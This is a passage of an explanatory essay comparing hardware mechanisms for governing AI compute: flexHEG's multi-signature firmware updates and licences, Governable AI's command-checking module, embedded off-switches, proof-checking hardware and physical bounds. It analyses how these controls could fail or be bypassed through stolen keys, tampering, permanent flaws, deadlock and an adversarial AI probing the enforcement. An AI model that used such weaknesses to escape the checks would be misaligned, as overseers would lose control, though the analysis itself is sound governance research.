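An owner could still stop at the cap, save the half-trained model and load it again as if it were new data. Petrie and Aarne therefore propose that the chips accept large amounts of outside data only after an auditor has inspected it or after a delay of perhaps three months. With that delay and a cap of 10²⁶ operations, a training run of 10²⁷ would take more than two years. The delay would also hold up honest owners whose data no auditor had yet inspected.

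In this design, both the counting code and the cap are updatable firmware. The permanent parts are the enclosure, the circuits and the start-up code that checks each update. No state can replace these parts later, so every state has to trust the hardware before it leaves the factory. The third report, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), suggests taking apart one in every thousand finished devices. If someone had tampered with 1,000 devices, the chance of catching at least one would be about 63%.

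Rival groups of states could each supply a guarantee processor built to the same specification, and the device would lock if the two ever disagreed. This would guard against a hidden backdoor in either processor. But an accidental mistake in one could also lock the device, and no update could correct a mistake in the circuits.

### Five signatures out of seven

A manufacturer normally signs its own firmware, so anyone who steals its signing key can change a rule. A flexHEG device would accept an update only with valid signatures from at least *k* of *n* named parties.

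Suppose seven governments each hold a key and an update needs five signatures. A thief with four keys can't change anything, and neither can four governments acting together. If two governments refuse to sign, the other five can still approve the update, but three refusals block it.

The table compares this with other arrangements. It assumes that each key has a 5% chance of being stolen during the chip's life, that each government has a 20% chance of refusing a correction the chips need, and that all these events are independent. Both percentages are invented.

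| Signatures needed | Refusals that block an update | Chance that a thief can forge an update | Chance that a needed correction fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 1 | 5% | 20% |
| 4 of 7 | 4 | About 1 in 5,000 | 3% |
| 5 of 7 | 3 | About 1 in 166,000 | 15% |
| 7 of 7 | 1 | Less than 1 in a billion | 79% |

On these figures, requiring five of seven keys makes forgery less likely than a single key does and blocks fewer needed corrections. Requiring all seven makes forgery almost impossible but blocks nearly four in five needed corrections.

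Governments don't decide independently. If five of seven must approve a rule, any three allies could block it, and any five could impose it on the other two. Aarne and Petrie give the example that states could vote to slow down a type of chip used mainly by one country, perhaps to make that country share its technology. They expect major states to insist on a veto for this reason, so their basic version requires every approver to sign.

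Larger changes could need more signatures. For example, four of the seven governments might be able to move a training cap anywhere between 10²⁵ and 10²⁷ operations, while new firmware would need six. An outdated cap would then be easier to correct than an enforcement flaw, because fixing the counting code requires new firmware. Even a harmless bug fix would need six signatures, because the chip cannot distinguish it from a change to the rules.

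An update can also change who must approve later updates. This would let the governments replace a stolen key or admit a new member. But under a plain five-of-seven rule, five governments could use the same power to remove the other two.

### When the approvers disagree

Approving an update does not make owners install it. Petrie and Aarne would require each chip to obtain a new licence at intervals, and each licence would state the oldest version of the rules it allows. If a chip has version 12 and the next licence requires version 13, the owner has to update before the current licence runs out, or the chip stops. Rollback protection then prevents a return to version 12.

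With three-month licences, an owner could ignore an urgent correction for up to three months. Shorter licences would reduce the delay, but owners would have more renewal deadlines and could miss one. A licence can arrive by any route, so even a chip with no internet connection could receive one.

If the chips only report what they have done and do not block anything, updates can be voluntary. Each report would include the version of the rules the chip was following, and others could decide whether to accept it.

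Aarne and Petrie give each firmware release an expiry date instead, which creates a risk of deadlock. In the five-of-seven example, suppose the current release expires on 31 March and three governments refuse to sign the next one. Every chip would lock on that date, including those in the four countries that wanted to continue. The three could therefore demand major concessions in return for their signatures.

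To prevent this, extending the current release could require fewer approvals than a new rule. If any four of the seven governments could extend it, the other three could block a new rule but could not shut the chips down. The old rule would stay in force, including any mistakes, until enough governments agreed on a replacement.

The number of signatures needed for an extension can also be too low. If one signature were enough, a government could publicly approve a stricter rule and secretly extend the old one for its own data centres. Chips could report which release they were running, but the government might explain missing reports by claiming that it had lost some chips.

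Aarne and Petrie also warn that a state might find a way to bypass the rules on a very large number of chips, which would give it a strong reason to withhold its signature from the repair. If every approver has to sign, it could block the repair alone, and in the five-of-seven scheme it would need two allies. It could then be "the only state not bound by the rules". If releases expired and extensions also needed its signature, it could shut down its rivals' chips. Aarne and Petrie think the mere possibility of this might make enforced rules unacceptable to important states.

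They conclude that an agreement based on reporting would probably be more stable. A chip would not stop a forbidden training run, but other states would find out and could abandon the agreement too. Their simple model gives a value of 1 to keeping the agreement and 0 to losing a race or suffering a catastrophe. Suppose winning is worth 1.5, and the first state to break away has a 75% chance of winning if no catastrophe occurs. If a race has a probability *p* of ending in catastrophe, breaking away is worth

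1.5 × 0.75 × (1 − *p*)

which falls below 1 when *p* is more than about 11%.

Enforced rules could make breaking away more tempting, because the other states would need time to free their own chips from the rules. If this raised the chance of winning to 90% (an invented figure) for the first state to break away, that state would still gain by doing so if *p* was below about 26%. Aarne and Petrie would prefer enforced rules if a brief violation could cause a catastrophe or bring a decisive advantage before anybody responded, but in 2025 they did not find this particularly plausible.

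A wrong rule also does less harm if chips only report violations. The weather service could exceed an outdated cap and explain why, although a state that wanted to train a dangerous model could exceed it too.

### A minimum of use that nobody can revoke

Most of flexHEG protects rules from chip owners, but an optional part called the baseline ruleset protects owners from the people who make the rules. If a licence fails to arrive or a release expires, the device falls back on a limited set of uses that no later decision can take away. Petrie and colleagues compare the baseline ruleset to a bill of rights. It might allow any computation on a group of chips too small to be dangerous, as well as particular programs that authorities have signed as safe, such as an approved model running with its safeguards.

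The promise is useful to owners only if nobody can revoke it, which also makes any mistakes in it permanent. Petrie and Aarne call this a major downside. They acknowledge that nobody could patch a security flaw in the fallback version without the users' cooperation.

Suppose the baseline allows groups of up to 16 chips (an invented number), provided that little data leaves each group. If the check on outgoing data has a permanent flaw, an owner could deliberately let the licence lapse and join hundreds of small groups into a large one. The approvers could keep improving the current rules, but those rules would have no effect on an owner who chose the baseline instead.

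The baseline itself can also be wrong. Petrie and colleagues note that the dangers of an approved model may become clear only long after its release. Better algorithms might also make 16 chips enough to do serious harm. If designers respond with a baseline that allows very little, it hardly protects owners. Aarne and Petrie expect early versions of flexHEG to lack a baseline because one is so hard to build.

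### Checking each command an AI system gives

Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Governable AI*, consider a different threat, an AI system that controls dangerous machinery and may be trying to cause harm. The AI runs on one device, and a "rule enforcement module" runs on another connected to the machinery. The module checks every command and can block or replace it. For example, if the AI steers a car too sharply for its speed, the module can substitute the sharpest turn the rules allow.

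Specialists in the subject, such as traffic regulators, write the rules in something close to ordinary language. A rule file takes effect only if it has a valid signature, and the designers can require signatures from *M* of *N* people. A different key signs the module itself. Both the rules and the module are therefore software that people can correct. Before the software runs, a security chip checks that nobody has altered it. The machines that create the signatures stay offline and can be switched off between uses.

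In the main experiment, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini had to find routes across small maps without leaving the road. Wang and colleagues generated ten maps of each size and tested the model ten times on each map. It succeeded in 90% of attempts on a 3 × 3 grid, 70% on a 5 × 5 grid and 10% on a 7 × 7 grid. When the module rejected illegal moves and told the model to try again, the model succeeded every time. This is good evidence that a simple checker can enforce a clear, correct rule. However, the model broke the rule by mistake and was not trying to defeat the checker.

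Wang and colleagues also offer a formal proof that an AI system of unlimited intelligence could not break the mechanism. The proof assumes that physical attacks are impossible and that people can write adequate rules. Wang and colleagues consider the completeness of the rules "not a technical issue". The proof therefore covers flaws in enforcement but not errors in the rules.

Even for enforcement, the proof is limited because the prototype relies on Linux, which has tens of millions of lines of code. A signature can show that nobody has altered Linux, but an unaltered copy can still contain a mistake that an attacker could exploit. Wang and colleagues also argue that, if standard cryptographic assumptions hold, even such an AI could forge a signature only by trying every possible key. That condition matters because, in the ROCA and HAWK cases, researchers used better mathematics to weaken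 the cryptography.

Two years earlier, the physicist Max Tegmark and the AI researcher Steve Omohundro proposed "provably compliant hardware" in *Provably safe systems* (2023), which would carry out an action only after checking a mathematical proof that the action met a formal specification. Even an untrustworthy AI system could write the proof, because no amount of intelligence makes it possible to prove something false. The fixed part could then be a small proof checker, and people could change the specifications under further formal rules. As with the counting code, a valid proof would not show that the cap itself was right.

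### Off-switches and physical bounds

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* proposes building the whole licence check into permanent circuits. Each of the thousands of security blocks on a chip would contain a fixed public key and track its own allowance of work. The allowance starts at zero when the chip is switched on, rises with each valid licence and falls as the chip works. When it runs out, the block stops performing a small task that the chip needs. Ten thousand blocks of 40,000 transistors each would use 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an Nvidia H100.

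The blocks contain no rule about AI, so the chip has no cap that can go out of date. Whoever signs the licences can apply a new policy the next day. The chip's owner depends completely on the signer, and *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* leaves open who that should be.

The chips need regular permission to keep running because an owner could block a signal telling them to stop. So if somebody destroyed every copy of the signing keys, all the chips that relied on them would stop for good. The proposal suggests keeping encrypted backups in several places and using different keys for different batches of chips. These precautions would reduce but not eliminate the risk of a "single point of failure", which is NVIDIA's objection to kill switches.

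The main version of the design in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* uses ECDSA, the family of signatures that includes the now doubtful P-256. A manufacturer could not replace the keys or the method after sale. The paper recommends mixing several methods on each chip, including some that use no cryptography, and this advice looks better now than in 2025.

*On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* (Young, 2025) proposes hardware limits on how fast an AI-controlled machine can move, how much force it can use and how far it can reach. These physical limits don't need keys. The argument starts from the premise that harm depends so much on context that no written specification can cover every case. In the paper's mathematical terms, the information *I* that a specification gives about a concept *O* is always less than the uncertainty *H*(*O*). This follows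 only if the specification leaves some cases unclear, which is a reasonable assumption for a concept as broad as harm.

Young would therefore use physical bounds to limit the damage a misunderstanding can do. A circuit breaker responds to the current in a wire, so neither the software's goals nor anyone's arguments can affect it. But a physical bound can still be wrong. A robot that can lift no more than 20 kilograms is less likely to crush somebody, but it also can't lift a heavy beam off a person trapped underneath. The proposal is still a concept and does not specify who could change the bounds. It also covers robots rather than data centres. The closest equivalent in data centres is probably the A800's slow link, which outlasted the export rule that prompted it.

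### Opinions about devices that mostly do not exist

Wang and colleagues built a prototype from existing components, but most of the other designs exist only on paper. *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?*, a forecasting essay, judges that flexHEG is not ready to deploy. Expert judgements about these devices are therefore predictions. Unlike consoles and phones, the devices have not been tested by years of attacks.

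RAND, a US research organisation, assessed two simpler options in a January 2024 working paper by Gabriel Kulp, Lennart Heim and others. With offline licensing, a chip can do a limited amount of work before it needs a new licence. With a fixed set, a chip can exchange data at high speed only with certain other chips, so a buyer cannot combine many small purchases into one large cluster. RAND was interested in whether the US government could exempt chips with such features from export controls, which would allow some sales that the rules would otherwise restrict.

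*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* grew out of an August 2024 workshop of specialists from several fields. The paper identifies open research questions and does not recommend a finished design.

The agreement among these publications is weaker evidence than their number suggests, because the same few people wrote many of them. Kulp contributed to the RAND paper and the workshop paper. James Petrie contributed to the workshop paper and the flexHEG reports, and wrote the off-switch proposal. Onni Aarne helped write all three flexHEG reports and, earlier, the CNAS report on governable chips.

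Although Heim worked on the RAND paper, he set out several cautions in a 2024 essay, *Considerations and Limitations for AI Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms*. A hardware feature helps only as new chips replace old ones, which takes years. Like any policy based on computing power, it also becomes less effective as better algorithms let people do more with fewer chips. He advised policymakers to work out exactly what assurance they need, then ask whether software, firmware or reports from cloud companies could provide it.

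The flexHEG designers' own figures support his point about time. Petrie and Aarne estimate that manufacturers would need one to four years to add the hardware to all leading chips. The previous generation of chips would then remain useful for developing the most advanced models for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. If manufacturers started in December 2026, the change would be complete between 2030 and 2034, although the designers had hoped for large-scale use by 2027.

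Based on these figures, a flaw in the permanent part of an AI chip could affect the most advanced work for around three or four years after the corrected chip went on sale. Owners would probably keep using the flawed chips for other work much longer.

Firmware is faster to change than hardware. Petrie and Aarne think manufacturers could add a licence requirement to existing chips with a firmware update, and manufacturers could later correct or remove it the same way. But firmware is easier to defeat by physical attack, because it relies on whatever secure boot the chip already has. The CAIS Action Fund says the location check it favours for the Chip Security Act needs only a software update.

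Ammann and Dalrymple, who advocate special hardware, concede in *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification* that software alone could in theory verify some claims about AI. For example, a developer could prove that it had trained a model in a particular way by using a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it.

It is much harder for a developer to prove that it has not also trained another model in secret. Petrie and colleagues propose that every chip in a data centre produce signed records of its work and idle time. If the records add up to the centre's full capacity, the chips had no unexplained time in which to train a hidden model. This is probably the best argument for special hardware, but it depends on inspectors knowing about every chip and on the records being trustworthy. The scheme does not require the chips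 to block anything.

### Where the designs agree and where they clash

| Design | Fixed after manufacture | Can change | Who must agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlexHEG | Enclosure, circuits, start-up code and any baseline ruleset | Rules, counting code and list of approvers | *k* of *n* parties, or all of them |
| Governable AI | Security chip that checks signatures | Rules and the module that enforces them | One signer or *M* of *N* for rules; the module's signer for the module |
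| Provably compliant hardware | Proof checker | Specifications | Depends on further formal rules |
| Embedded off-switches | Licence-checking circuits and public keys | Each new licence | Whoever holds the signing keys |
| Physical bounds | Limits on speed, force and reach | Software that works within the limits | Not stated |

All of these designs except physical bounds make the checking mechanism permanent and let people revise the judgements about AI. The Xbox One gives this arrangement some practical support, since Microsoft kept the permanent part small and could replace almost everything else. The off-switches have the most fixed circuitry, but it consists mainly of many copies of a few simple designs. Copying protects against an attack on one block at a time but not against a mistake that all the copies share, so it matters that the blocks on a chip are not all alike.

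The designers disagree much more about who should hold the keys. Wang and colleagues suggest that a majority in parliament might sign the rules, while Aarne and Petrie mostly discuss agreements between major states. A flexHEG owner could even hold the only key. The device would then restrain nobody against their will, but the owner could still use it to prove things to others.

Aarne and Petrie also describe an arrangement in which a licence from any one of several states is enough to keep a chip running. The chip would stop only if all of those states refused, which protects an owner from one hostile government. But each state could keep licensing its own chips, so the arrangement would do little to restrain the states themselves.

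Irrevocable promises create a similar conflict. The off-switch design includes none, because a chip without a licence does nothing. FlexHEG's baseline would guarantee owners some minimum use. Dalrymple's original flexHEG concept also required that no later update could turn the device into a tool for covert surveillance. Owners have good reason to want such promises, particularly if they don't trust the approvers. But engineers would have to put each promise into a part of the device that approvers cannot change, so any mistake there would be permanent.

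One compromise is a "ratchet", which lets rules become looser but never stricter. Designers could achieve this by making all updates voluntary, since owners would install only those that gave them more freedom. Owners would not have to fear a harsher rule later. However, whoever approves updates could not tighten a cap that had become too loose, or make owners install a fix for a bypass.

Petrie and colleagues also suggest that owners could bind their own chips to a rule for a fixed period. Nobody, including the owner, could cancel the commitment early, and the chips could prove to others that it was in force. If the rule turned out to be wrong, the owner would be stuck with it only until the period ended. Rival developers could make matching commitments and promise to renew them well before they expired, so that if one developer failed to renew, the others would have some warning.
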